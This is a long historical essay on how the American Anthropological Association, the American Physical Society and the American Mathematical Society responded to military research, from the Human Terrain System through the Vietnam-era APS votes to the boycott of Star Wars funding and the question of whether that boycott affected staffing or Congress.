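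It is unclear whether the AAA's statement added much to that disapproval. In its memo of 10 October 2007, three weeks before the statement, the commission already described the anthropologists gathering data for the military as "an extremely small minority". Montgomery McFate, the anthropologist who helped to found HTS, had complained that her discipline had spent thirty years isolated in its ivory tower. If she was right, the shortage of anthropologists working with the military dated back to the Vietnam War, so the AAA's condemnation may have prolonged it but could not have started it.

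People soon had other reasons to stay away from the programme. Three of its social scientists had been killed by the end of 2009, and the authorities charged one team member with murder after he shot an Afghan man in revenge for an attack on a colleague. Anyone who turned down a job that year could have done so because of the AAA's code or because of the deaths.

The change in employment terms had a larger measurable effect on HTS than anything the AAA did. In early 2009 the Army converted the deployed staff from contractors to government employees, because a new agreement with Iraq had made contractors subject to Iraqi courts. The conversion was chaotic, and by Green's account more than a third of the deployed workforce quit. No comparable wave of departures followed the AAA board's 2007 statement, and HTS grew from six teams to more than 500 employees over the next two years.

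The Human Terrain System (HTS) could grow because the Army didn't need anthropologists in particular. HTS gave BAE a list of acceptable degrees that included sociology, social psychology, geography, political science and area studies. The American Political Science Association, whose members were eligible for the same posts, had no significant debate about the programme. According to DVIDS's *Human Terrain Team*, a member of a team in Babil, south of Baghdad, told a military reporter that none of them had been an expert on Iraq before they came. Brian Price found that people with humanities backgrounds also did well. The commanders who praised their teams were therefore mostly praising people over whom the AAA had no influence.

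Wintersteen feared that the people hired in place of the anthropologists who stayed at home would be worse, and they may have been. Careless hiring makes that hard to test, because a brigade with a poor team couldn't tell whether a good anthropologist had refused the post or BAE had never looked for one.

### Why the programme ended

HTS closed on 30 September 2014, but hardly anyone outside the program noticed until the following summer. The Army told USA Today that there was "no longer a requirement for HTS teams in theater".

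The troop withdrawals fit this explanation well. The teams left Iraq in 2012, after most of the troops had gone. The Army began cutting the number of teams in Afghanistan in 2013, as brigades went home and automatic cuts reduced the federal budget. The programme was built to advise combat brigades, so it had little to do once they left. It would probably have shrunk in much the same way if the AAA had never issued a statement.

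Many people attributed the closure of the Human Terrain System (HTS) to scandal, but according to Davies, nobody has produced evidence linking the programme's early misconduct to its closure. Army investigators had found evidence of sexual harassment, and some staff had claimed to work more than twelve hours a day, seven days a week, while doing little. USA Today publicised these findings from 2013 onwards, and Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman from California, took up the cause. But the investigation covered 2006 to 2010, and the programme lasted another four years. By then HTS had a new director and stricter hiring, and in 2014 the Army's auditors found it well run, according to Green. Green helped to administer the programme and may be generous to it, but Davies raises the same objection about the dates.

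Congress had its best chance to end the programme much earlier. In 2009 the armed services committees of both houses still supported HTS, and one encouraged the Pentagon to extend the teams to the Pacific, Latin America and Africa. CounterPunch's *Congress Rewards Failure, Puts Personnel in Harms Way* (2009) condemned this support. Then, between late 2009 and early 2010, Congress withheld tens of millions of dollars and ordered an independent assessment. The AAA published its second report in the same months, and the report may have contributed. Green, however, traces the programme's trouble to complaints that its own unhappy staff had been making to inspectors and elected representatives. HTS was reformed and continued to operate.

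Some of the most damaging critics were in the military. Ben Connable, a Marine officer, argued in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009) that HTS was a costly quick fix that undermined the armed forces' efforts to train their own cultural experts. Brian Price names Colonel Gian Gentile as another officer who held this view. Their objection was about how the money was spent and didn't depend on concerns about informed consent.

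The withdrawals don't explain why no other command took over the teams. The managers of HTS saw the end of the wars coming, and from at least 2012 they tried to move the teams to the special operations forces or another Army command, without success. The Pacific Command considered a larger group of its own but never got funding for it. Brian Price, who describes these efforts, doesn't know why the attempts with the special operations forces failed, but he thinks that critics in the press, in Congress and among anthropologists hastened the programme's end. If the AAA's condemnation contributed to the closure, it most likely did so by discouraging other commands from adopting the programme, because a general with a shrinking budget had little reason to take on something with so many opponents. But that is conjecture, and the budget might have been reason enough.

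Part of HTS survived. In 2016 USA Today reported that the programme was alive under a new name, and Davies dismissed the report as more bad journalism. Davies was right that the teams embedded with combat units had gone, but according to Brian Price, the Global Cultural Knowledge Network remained at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. There a contractor kept the old reports and some of the research staff who had supported the teams from the United States.

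The military also bought cultural analysis through contractors, which had been advertising for "sociocultural" intelligence analysts since at least 2012. Applicants needed a top-secret clearance but often only a bachelor's degree. Brian Price regretted that the clearance requirement shut out most academics. The requirement also meant that few future analysts would be anthropologists whom the AAA could hope to persuade.

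## The American Physical Society's votes during the Vietnam War

American physicists had much closer ties to the military than anthropologists did. After 1945 some stayed at weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, and many others did open research at universities with military funding. Charles Schwartz, a nuclear theorist at Berkeley, had an Air Force grant that paid his summer salary and supported his graduate students. Eminent physicists also advised the government, especially after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and President Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, argues that this generation treated weapons work as a matter of individual conscience and tried to change policy mainly by persuading officials.

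JASON was a group of about forty academic scientists, mostly physicists, who from about 1960 spent their summers working on secret problems for the Pentagon. In 1966 its members reported that bombing North Vietnam had done little to stop supplies from moving south along the Ho Chi Minh trail. They proposed a barrier of mines, barbed wire and hidden sensors instead. The sensors would send signals to computers in Thailand, which would direct aircraft to targets. The Pentagon adopted the barrier but continued the bombing it was supposed to replace.

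John Wheeler and Charles Townes, two of JASON's five senior advisers, were presidents of the American Physical Society (APS) in 1966 and 1967. But outsiders knew nothing about JASON's work on Vietnam until The New York Times published the leaked Pentagon Papers in 1971, according to *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023). Most APS members were therefore unaware of this work when they voted in 1968 on whether their society should take positions on public issues.

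### The Schwartz amendment

Schwartz had spent the summer of 1962 with JASON, which didn't invite him back. He turned against the war in 1966, after his brother died in a plane crash and he began to rethink his politics. The next year he wrote a letter urging physicists to oppose the war and sent it to Physics Today, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, to which APS belongs. The editors rejected the letter because it did not concern "physics as physics" or "physicists as physicists".

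Schwartz responded by collecting 248 signatures for an amendment to the society's constitution. The amendment would require APS to hold a member ballot on a resolution "on any matter of concern to the society" if 1 per cent of the members, or about 240 people, backed it.

Even the amendment's supporters disagreed about what it would allow. Jay Orear led the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded to campaign on nuclear policy. He thought the APS Council would have to reject a resolution against the war as outside the society's purpose. Schwartz wrote in *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?* that any resolution with enough signatures was by definition a matter of concern. He wanted APS to confront the war because physicists shared responsibility for it with everyone else.

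Letters to Physics Today ran more than four to one against him. Eugene Wigner, another of JASON's senior advisers, said it would be "a corruption of democracy" for every society to discuss politics regardless of its purpose. Wigner and Edward Teller, who also opposed the amendment, had both spent years advising the government on weapons, so they clearly accepted physicists influencing policy and objected only to APS doing it.

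Some opponents agreed with Schwartz about the war. Eugene Saletan of Northeastern University had demonstrated against it and advised a radical student group, but he wanted one organisation where physicists could leave politics alone. F. Jona of IBM asked whether Schwartz had considered that APS might vote to support the war. On the other side, Martin Perl of Stanford argued that silence was itself partisan because it helped the government continue the war.

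APS mailed the ballots in May 1968. The Council enclosed a statement explaining why members should vote no, which left Schwartz's supporters no chance to reply. Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues protested in *Electioneering at the polls*, and nine physicists at the University of Pittsburgh, including some opponents of the amendment, demanded a new vote. The society's president, John Bardeen, and its executive secretary, W. W. Havens, answered that the Council had been split over whether to take a position at all, and that it had put the statement in with the ballots because a separate mailing would have cost more than $2,000. They conceded that saving the money this way was "perhaps unwise".

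The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes and lost with roughly a quarter, according to Physics Today's *Controversy Warms as APS Sets Public-Issue Session*. The Council treated Schwartz unfairly, but this probably didn't change the result. The letters had gone heavily against the amendment before anyone received a ballot.

APS had not always kept out of politics. In 1948 it publicly attacked the House Un-American Activities Committee for its treatment of Edward Condon, a former APS president (Gerjuoy, *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights*, 2015). Schwartz also complained that APS had invited President Johnson to a meeting and that a photograph of Johnson with Townes had appeared in print, which Schwartz considered an endorsement of the war. A society can invite a president without agreeing with him, so the photograph is weak evidence that APS took political positions.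 The Condon case is better evidence that it would do so when the government threatened a physicist.

### The March amendment

In October 1971 Robert March, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, submitted a petition with 276 signatures to change the society's statement of purpose. Under his amendment, APS would work to improve "the quality of life for all people" and would "shun those activities which are judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind", though March did not specify who would judge them.

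This omission dominated the letters in Physics Today's *The APS Amendment on Professional Responsibility*. Albert Menard of the University of Florida asked whether the Council, a ballot, or the referees of each paper would decide what was harmful. He added that some people thought eating meat was the most harmful thing a person could do, and asked whether APS would ban it from banquets. John Vig asked whether the harmful activities included cooperating with the Defense Department, or building enormously expensive particle accelerators while people starved. W. James Lyons, a member of the Council's committee on the constitution, warned that a zealous review board could expel thousands of physicists who worked at laboratories.

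March replied that he didn't want a committee to judge anyone. Only an "overwhelming consensus" of the membership, reached after a full public debate, would count. APS had no power to expel or even censure members at the time. He hoped the debate would make physicists face the consequences of their work, and that those whose activities most colleagues abhorred would have to defend those activities in public.

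His answer made the amendment safer but nearly useless. An overwhelming consensus against weapons work was very unlikely in a society with so many members at military laboratories and defence companies. Members had also voted down Schwartz's ballots in 1968, which were the obvious way to find out whether such a consensus existed.

Robert Maurer of the University of Illinois probably made the best objection. Since nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, he expected the judges to rely on superficial signs such as who had paid for it. When the military funds basic research, the sponsor's name may well be the only thing a committee could check.

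Havens reported in *Voluntary dues will demonstrate support* (August 1973) that the amendment lost by 4,388 votes to 3,579. In *Physicists and public policy*, Casper blamed the phrase about judging, which he said had put off many otherwise sympathetic members. Two of the published letters support his explanation, since their writers would have accepted the sentence without that phrase. March would have had a majority if 405 opponents had switched sides. But if the two-thirds rule of 1968 still applied, he needed more than 1,700 to switch, and it is less clear that better wording would have achieved that.

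March's share of the vote, 45 per cent, was much higher than Schwartz's mostly because turnout was lower. About half of the society's 24,000 members voted in 1968, which implies roughly 3,000 votes for Schwartz and 9,000 against. March got only about 600 more votes than Schwartz, while the number of votes against fell by half.

### The arguments for staying out

Barry Casper taught physics at Carleton College and chaired the society's new Forum on Physics and Society. In 1974 he set out four arguments that members had made for keeping APS out of public issues, and answered each.

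Opponents said that physicists had no special competence on social questions. Casper replied that many physicists knew a lot about weapons, arms control, energy and science policy. This is a good answer for missile defence, where a physicist can work out whether a system is likely to function, but it doesn't help much with the Vietnam War, on which Schwartz had admitted that physicists had no unique competence. Even Teller thought the APS could speak out when all reputable physicists agreed on a question of fact that the public misunderstood.

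Members also worried that politics would dilute or disrupt the society's meetings and journals. Casper thought extra sessions and articles would simply serve the people who wanted them. He was right about the sessions, which were consistently among the most popular at APS meetings.

A harder argument to answer was that the government might cut funding for physics or stop trusting its scientific advisers if APS took sides in political controversies. Casper replied that physicists needed to re-examine their relationship with the government anyway, because they had never debated how much federal research money should go to military work. He also thought the advisers were a small, self-perpetuating group that had passed itself off as the voice of science for too long.

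That reply is mostly an acceptance of the risk, which was real. When some of President Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans, he dismantled the advisory system that Eisenhower had built. But those advisers had spoken as individuals, so the APS could not have protected the system by staying silent.

A final objection was that physicists who wanted to be political could join other organisations, such as the Federation of American Scientists. Casper answered that only the physicists' own society could make policy work respectable, at a time when colleagues regarded anyone who did it full-time as a dropout. This is a strong argument for fellowships and prizes, but not for official positions, which Casper didn't want either. He criticised the Council for letting the society's president send senators his views on energy policy, and proposed that APS send them several papers with conflicting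 views.

### What the society built instead

In April 1969 APS held a debate in Washington on the antiballistic missile system that the government planned to deploy. More than 2,000 people came. The four speakers, who included Wigner and the physicist Hans Bethe, strayed into politics although the organisers had restricted them to technical aspects. During the same meeting, a new protest group called Scientists for Social and Political Action led about 250 physicists to the White House, and delegations visited the offices of more than 60 senators to argue against the system.

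A more permanent change began with a petition by Brian Schwartz and Emanuel Maxwell, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 500 people signed it, asking for a new APS division to discuss physics and society. The proposal didn't require APS to take a position on anything, and members overwhelmingly approved it in a poll. The Forum on Physics and Society opened in January 1972 and soon had about 2,000 members, though its annual budget was only $4,200.

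The Forum organised sessions on subjects such as secrecy, energy and the military uses of lasers, but it sometimes struggled to find people to argue both sides. In 1973 Earl Callen, its former chairman, could not get anyone from the Pentagon or its advisory committees to defend the government's secrecy policy.

The Forum also persuaded the Council to pay for two physicists to spend a year working for Congress. More than forty people applied, and the first fellows started in September 1973. One worked on the petroleum shortage and the other helped set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. In 1974 the Forum began awarding two annual prizes, one for promoting the use of physics for the public good and one for helping the public understand such issues. In 1975 the society added a Panel on Public Affairs, which later organised expert studies of reactor safety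 and, in the 1980s, directed-energy weapons.

The society's leaders still set limits on the discussion. William Davidon, a pacifist at Haverford College, planned to argue at a Forum session in April 1972 that scientists should resist the war, including by disabling equipment meant to kill people. The leaders refused to print his abstract in the society's bulletin. Callen thought suppressing it would do more harm than publishing it, and Orear called the decision censorship. Another speaker, Pierre Noyes of Stanford, photocopied abstracts and handed them out at the meeting.

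### Protest groups and the campaign against JASON

Martin Perl and Charles Schwartz had founded Scientists for Social and Political Action at the APS meeting in January 1969, and about 300 people came to its first gathering. Perl told them that it would not be a radical organisation, but Schwartz then contradicted him. The group later admitted engineers and became known as SESPA.

SESPA called for a boycott of scientists from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and promoted a pledge not to take part in war research. Its Boston chapter turned the newsletter into a radical magazine, Science for the People, and the movement eventually took the magazine's name. The new tone drove away moderates, including Perl, who turned to the Forum.

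SESPA had trouble winning over ordinary physicists. At the 1971 APS meeting in New York, 40 to 50 protesters occupied the stage before a speech by Edwin Land, the president of Polaroid, whose identification system helped South Africa enforce apartheid. They gave the microphone to a member of a Polaroid workers' group, and Land spoke afterwards. Weinrub (1971), in *Polaroid Struggle Lands at NY APS Meeting*, was proud of the action but admitted it hadn't attracted support. Only about 30 people came to SESPA's planning meetings each night, both before and after the protest.

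The Pentagon Papers gave the protesters a more specific target, JASON. Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* describes how anti-war academics and students occupied the physics building at Columbia University in April 1972. That June the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann, a JASON member, went to Paris to lecture on quarks. He refused to answer questions about his advisory work, and protesters stopped him from speaking. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early because another member, Sidney Drell, would not discuss JASON, and a protest in Trieste ended in violent clashes with the police.

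In December SESPA's Berkeley chapter published *Science Against the People* (Schwartz 1972), a booklet that named JASON's members. Harold Lewis, who had chaired JASON, wrote to Schwartz that its members were getting anonymous phone calls threatening their children's lives. Schwartz and his colleague Martin Brown answered that JASON's part in killing people in Asia justified publishing the names. SESPA had in effect censured JASON's members without a vote or a hearing, which is what many of March's critics had feared APS would do.

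JASON's members argued that they had made the war less terrible. They had criticised the bombing, and four scientists connected with the group, including Freeman Dyson, had written a report advising against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Dyson said he was proud of the report. Marvin Goldberger, who had chaired JASON's steering committee, blamed the military for using the sensor barrier alongside the bombing instead of in place of it.

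Dyson's defence is better than Goldberger's. A report against nuclear weapons can do little harm even if officials ignore it, although it is uncertain whether they would have used such weapons without it. The barrier, by contrast, helped aircraft find targets however the Pentagon chose to use it. Wolf and Jorgensen had raised the same objection to the anthropologists' work in Thailand. Ienna and Turchetti found that the argument changed few minds on either side.

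### Whether physicists left weapons work

APS never asked its members to give up weapons work, so it probably led few of them to do so. The fellowships let a few physicists spend a year in another career, and the prizes honoured people who already opposed the arms race or wrote for the public. Weapons designers could belong to the Forum and keep doing the same work.

Some scientists did withdraw from military work, but for other reasons. Noyes, a former group leader at Livermore, broke with military science in 1970 because of how the United States was fighting in Southeast Asia. George Kistiakowsky, a veteran science adviser, had worked on the sensor barrier in the hope of ending the war sooner. He quietly resigned from government service when the military used the barrier to prolong the war.

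Charles Schwartz gave up his own military funding after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon-funded research to have a clear military use. The law raised a question that APS had declined to put to its members, and Schwartz asked the Air Force how his theoretical work on atoms qualified. Officials told him it was "vital to the aerospace mission" but said they couldn't be more specific for security reasons. He ended the contract, as he told The Washington Post in 1970.

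Weapons laboratories probably had little trouble replacing the physicists who left. Weinrub wrote in 1971 that jobs in physics were impossible to find, so anyone who turned down a military post probably had competitors who needed it. The APS petitions drew only 248 and 276 signatures, which also suggests that few members were ready to give up their careers over the issue, though signing a petition is different from refusing a job.

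Eminent advisers were harder to replace. After Nixon dismantled the old advisory system, his administration relied more on scientists from industry and the military. According to Bridger, these advisers were less independent than the physicists who had advised Eisenhower and Kennedy, and officials often expected them to approve decisions they had already made.

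## The physicists' and mathematicians' refusal of "Star Wars" money

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and other ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. Thomsen points out in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) that, to work, the system would probably have had to stop thousands of warheads without missing any.

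In late 1984 the Pentagon's SDI Organization opened an office to bring in universities and small businesses. The office began recruiting academics the next spring and soon had about 3,000 inquiries. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, the office's director, James Ionson, told a meeting of university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and encourage Congress to be more generous. The president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology protested that his university "will not be so used". In 1988 Charles asked Ionson, for *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, whether he had set out to win support on campuses. Ionson called the idea "absolute garbage", which is hard to reconcile with his 1985 remarks.

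### The pledge

In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign against taking SDI money. With John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, they circulated a non-participation pledge among scientists and engineers across the country. They didn't need the approval of the American Physical Society (APS), whose members had twice voted against involving it in such questions during the Vietnam War.

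The pledge called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". It argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race and endanger arms control treaties. It also warned that SDI would bring secrecy into universities, because officials admitted they might classify any unclassified project that succeeded.

A physicist could accept all these reasons to oppose SDI and still take its money for harmless research. The pledge therefore added that anyone who took part would lend her university's name to the programme and help it win political acceptance, whatever she thought of it. The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, told Physics Today that every application for funding would convey an endorsement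 to Congress that no disclaimer could cancel. The argument was strong in 1985 because Ionson was telling academics much the same thing to recruit them.

The pledge spread quickly in physics departments. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed. A news report that October, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, reported that 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians at Princeton had done so. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives the organisers' totals for 13 May 1986: 3,700 faculty members, 2,800 graduate students, and majorities in 59 physics departments.

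Engineers were more interested in SDI money. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories rarely chose who paid for their work, so for some of them signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Opponents at the laboratories instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,100 people signed it.

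British scientists started a similar pledge in 1986. By early November its promoters had taken it to at least 30 science departments at 24 universities, where 545 of the 1,051 scientists had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

Because a petition can't show what non-signers think, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the APS directory. The physicists opposed deploying a system by 62 per cent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 per cent to 21. The Union had an obvious interest in the result, but it also published the finding on research, which didn't help its cause.

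That figure is awkward for the pledge, because most physicists wanted somebody to do the kind of work that the signatories were refusing. A physicist could think that laser research was worth paying for and still not want the Pentagon to use her name to promote a missile shield. A majority of signatures in a physics department therefore did not mean that most physicists wanted the research to stop.

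### Academic freedom and pressure from the Pentagon

Jack Ruina of MIT was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. His *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* argued that academics, who constantly judge one another's work, must judge it on academic merit. He thought they damage the university when they also press one another about which causes are just. A young physicist at Princeton who wanted an SDI grant would have known that three-quarters of her senior colleagues had publicly pledged not to take the money, and that some of them might later decide whether to promote her.

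Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that the money was already political because the administration and Congress had decided to spend it on SDI. He said scientists had no duty to accept it and should be free to tell others why they refused. That is a good answer, but his other argument is less convincing. He argued that academic integrity mattered little beside the danger of a nuclear war that might destroy the universities. People could use that reasoning to justify almost any pressure on a colleague whose work they considered dangerous enough.

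The boycott remained voluntary. Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. The university's vice-president for research believed they had realised that a ban would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. The Tufts University faculty passed a non-binding resolution against SDI research on campus, which the administration declined to follow. MIT's provost held that academic freedom allowed professors both to denounce SDI and to work for it.

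The Pentagon also put pressure on scientists who opposed its aims. Donald Hicks, its undersecretary for research, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he did not much want to fund people who were outspoken against the department's aims, "even for basic research". The next year he said in an interview that critics were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to give them money. The Pentagon then said he had been speaking hypothetically. *Science and the Military*, a January 1988 special issue of the radical magazine *Science for the People*, reports that the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff in 1985 to stop working with anyone who had publicly opposed SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

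The Wall Street Journal supported Hicks, arguing that the country should not have to subsidise the signatories' virtue. Taxpayers don't owe any physicist a grant, but the Pentagon was supposed to be buying research, and a physicist's opinion of missile defence has no bearing on the quality of her work on crystals. Hicks also made Ruina's worry look one-sided, because colleagues could make life unpleasant for a physicist who took SDI money, but Hicks controlled the Pentagon's research contracts, including those unrelated to SDI.

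Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign a Union of Concerned Scientists statement against SDI because he had not studied the programme. He thought that a scientist should "await the data" before taking sides. His objection also applies to the pledge, whose signatories declared a reliable defence infeasible although few of them can have examined the weapons in detail.

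### The American Physical Society's study of the weapons

In November 1983 the APS Council authorised a study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) and hoped that the government would let the authors see secret material. The Pentagon's head of research welcomed the plan. He wrote that an independent study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

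Both chairmen were laser specialists. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard had won a Nobel Prize for his work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Air Force's weapons laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Military Academy, so SDI's supporters could not easily dismiss the group as campaigners. The group had access to classified information but took no federal money. Two foundations gave $200,000 each, and APS paid the rest.

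In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis compared the power each weapon would need to destroy a missile with what laboratories had achieved. A ground-based excimer laser, which makes ultraviolet light from short-lived gas molecules, would have to deliver at least 100 million joules in a single pulse or a very short burst of pulses. The best existing laser delivered about 10,000 joules, one ten-thousandth of the minimum. Atomic iodine lasers needed to be at least 100,000 times as powerful as they were, and the accelerators for particle beams needed 100 times the voltage.

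The physicists also considered how the Soviet Union could respond. It could release decoys, harden its missiles or attack the satellites that carried the weapons, and they thought these measures might well be easier and cheaper than the defence.

They found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and estimated that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to find out. This counted against deploying such weapons soon. It also gave some support to Penzias, since the people who had seen the secret data were less certain than the signatories of the pledge. The comparison isn't exact, because the pledge concerned a reliable defence of the whole population by any means, and the study covered only lasers and particle beams.

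Because the study group had access to secrets, the Pentagon could control when its report appeared. The group submitted the report in September 1986, and in December the SDI Organization declared roughly half of it classified. The group rewrote passages, rejected a censored version and negotiated to restore some of the cuts, and APS finally released the report on 23 April 1987. In *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, Yoo reported that several members said the defence secretary was holding it up for political reasons. Another member told Physics Today that the report was late because nobody in the government wanted to read 800 pages. The access was probably worth the delay, because it allowed George Pake, who led the APS review of the study, to assure readers that no secret information would invalidate its basic conclusions, which physicists outside the government could not have done.

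The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's response, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), praised the technical chapters as "valuable" and said that officials would use them as a benchmark for progress, but complained that they contained no analysis to justify the estimate of a decade. It also objected to a separate statement in which the APS Council said that SDI should not be "a controlling factor" in security planning and arms control. This objection had some merit, since the study group had deliberately left out arms control and strategic stability and, the officials noted, several of its members had not been consulted about the Council's wording.

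Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, found a mistake in the summary of the APS study, which said that the main chemical lasers needed to be at least a hundred times as powerful. The true factor was 20. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the study's two chairmen admitted the error and blamed it on classification rules that had changed during the Pentagon's review. They added that engineers could not scale up the laser in question much further, so the correction did little for SDI's prospects.

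More importantly, the study did not assess interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it. Pake acknowledged that the SDI Organization had begun to favour these for early deployment while the physicists were at work. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* therefore called the report good physics "as far as it goes", but argued that it could not show whether the United States could deploy a defence in the 1990s.

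In 2025 APS again published a technical study, this time of defences against a small number of North Korean missiles. A panel of physicists and engineers compared what such a defence would require with what existing and proposed systems could do, and found that even this limited task was very difficult. As in 1987, APS left its members to decide whether to work on missile defence.

### The mathematicians' ballot

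The American Mathematical Society (AMS) took a position that APS had avoided, although mathematicians had much less SDI money to refuse. Bill Thurston, a mathematician at Princeton, put the total at about a million dollars in *Military Funding in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1987). He was also worried about a new $10 million Pentagon programme and about military funding in general. He thought the most valuable thing the military bought from academics was access to their minds, and that its grants also discouraged them from criticising weapons programmes. He warned that if a department shared out a large military grant among its graduate students, a student with scruples might have to take the money or leave.

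Thurston's group brought two motions to the society's meeting in January 1987. The first said that the AMS would "lend no support" to Star Wars, because participation by universities and professional organisations gave it "a spurious scientific legitimacy". The society's representatives were not to seek money for SDI research or connect mathematicians with the agencies offering it. The second motion asked the representatives to work for a larger share of civilian funding. Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds* reports that individual members would remain free to accept SDI grants.

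The society put these motions and three milder ones to a member ballot in January 1988. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that nearly twice as many people voted as in a normal election of officers. The American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) record 7,075 ballots. The motion against supporting SDI passed with 57 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against, and the rest abstained. Its 4,034 supporters were about a fifth of the society's roughly 20,000 members. The motion on civilian funding received 74 per cent.

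The AMS motion probably passed because it bound only the society's representatives and required little of individual mathematicians. The amendment that physicists had rejected in 1973, by contrast, might have led colleagues to judge one another's research. The American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991) include a report by William Browder, a former president, who noted that the motion had "called for inaction" and that the officers had complied by doing nothing.

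The motion on civilian funding caused more trouble. Browder reported that Pentagon officials who funded mathematics had turned noticeably cold towards the AMS, and that a substantial number of members had taken offence and resigned. The society's officers lobbied for the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, but a 1990 budget agreement prevented Congress from moving defence savings to civilian programmes. Browder could not point to any shift in funding that made up for the lost members and goodwill.

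### Whether SDI ran short of researchers

Some scientists gave up work or money. Science for the People profiled several of them, including Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, who left optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it. Richard Ruquist resigned from a defence contractor in 1987, citing his own calculations and the Pentagon's plans for early deployment, but not the pledge. But at Cornell, where the boycott had begun, an electrical engineer was using SDI money in 1988 to grow semiconductor crystals.

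SDI's funding of universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, the year the pledge reached 6,500 signatures. That increase doesn't suggest a shortage of willing researchers. Funding fell to $101 million in 1987, after allowing for inflation. Refusals might explain some of that fall, but so might a change in the budget or the end of some early contracts. The 3,000 inquiries in 1985 gave the office plenty of people to approach, but an inquiry didn't commit anyone to taking part.

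Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, pointed out that very little of its research was basic. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but he was probably right that it had not reached most of the people SDI depended on. Support for the pledge was strongest among academic physicists, and most of the work was for engineers and staff at companies and weapons laboratories.

It is hard for a boycott to leave a research programme short of staff. If a programme needs *n* people, *N* people could do the work, and a share *r* of those *N* refuse, then *N*(1 − *r*) remain, and the programme runs short only if *r* is greater than 1 − *n*/*N*. A programme that needs a tenth of the available researchers can fill every post unless more than nine-tenths of them refuse.

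In Britain, 545 of 1,051 scientists (52 per cent) refused Star Wars money. The other 506 were still available, so the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have run short of people only if it had needed more than 506 from their departments.

SDI almost certainly needed fewer British scientists than the boycott left available. Britain had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by the autumn of 1986. Government laboratories got £8 million of this, and £6.5 million went to a study of a defence system for Europe, which leaves £11.2 million. Even if all of that had gone to the departments the organisers visited, and each scientist had cost £50,000 to employ and equip, it would have paid for only 224 people. The boycott would then have caused a shortage only if more than 79 per cent had refused. A 52 per cent refusal would have been enough only if each scientist had cost less than about £22,000.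 The organisers had also not reached every department, so the actual pool was larger and the threshold higher.

The result is different for rare skills. If only ten people understand a technique and a programme needs eight of them, three refusals leave it short. The formula also treats all researchers as equally good. Ionson had orders to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country, and when many of them refused, he reportedly said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". If he was wrong, SDI could have filled all its posts and still suffered from the boycott, but nobody seems to have measured the quality of its research.

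### The effect on Congress

The organisers had hoped mainly to change minds in Washington, which didn't require causing a shortage of researchers. In 1986 General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, said that the opponents' drive for signatures was "having a lot of impact", and that he would very much have liked to have many of these people on his side. In October 1987 an SDI spokesman said that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Abrahamson's statement is better evidence, because he had no reason to exaggerate his opponents' success.

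Critics in Congress were slowing the programme's growth, but it remained very large. For 1988 the administration asked for $5.7 billion, and Congress tried to cut this by $2 billion. Even the reduced sum would have been nearly four times what the government had spent on such research in 1983.

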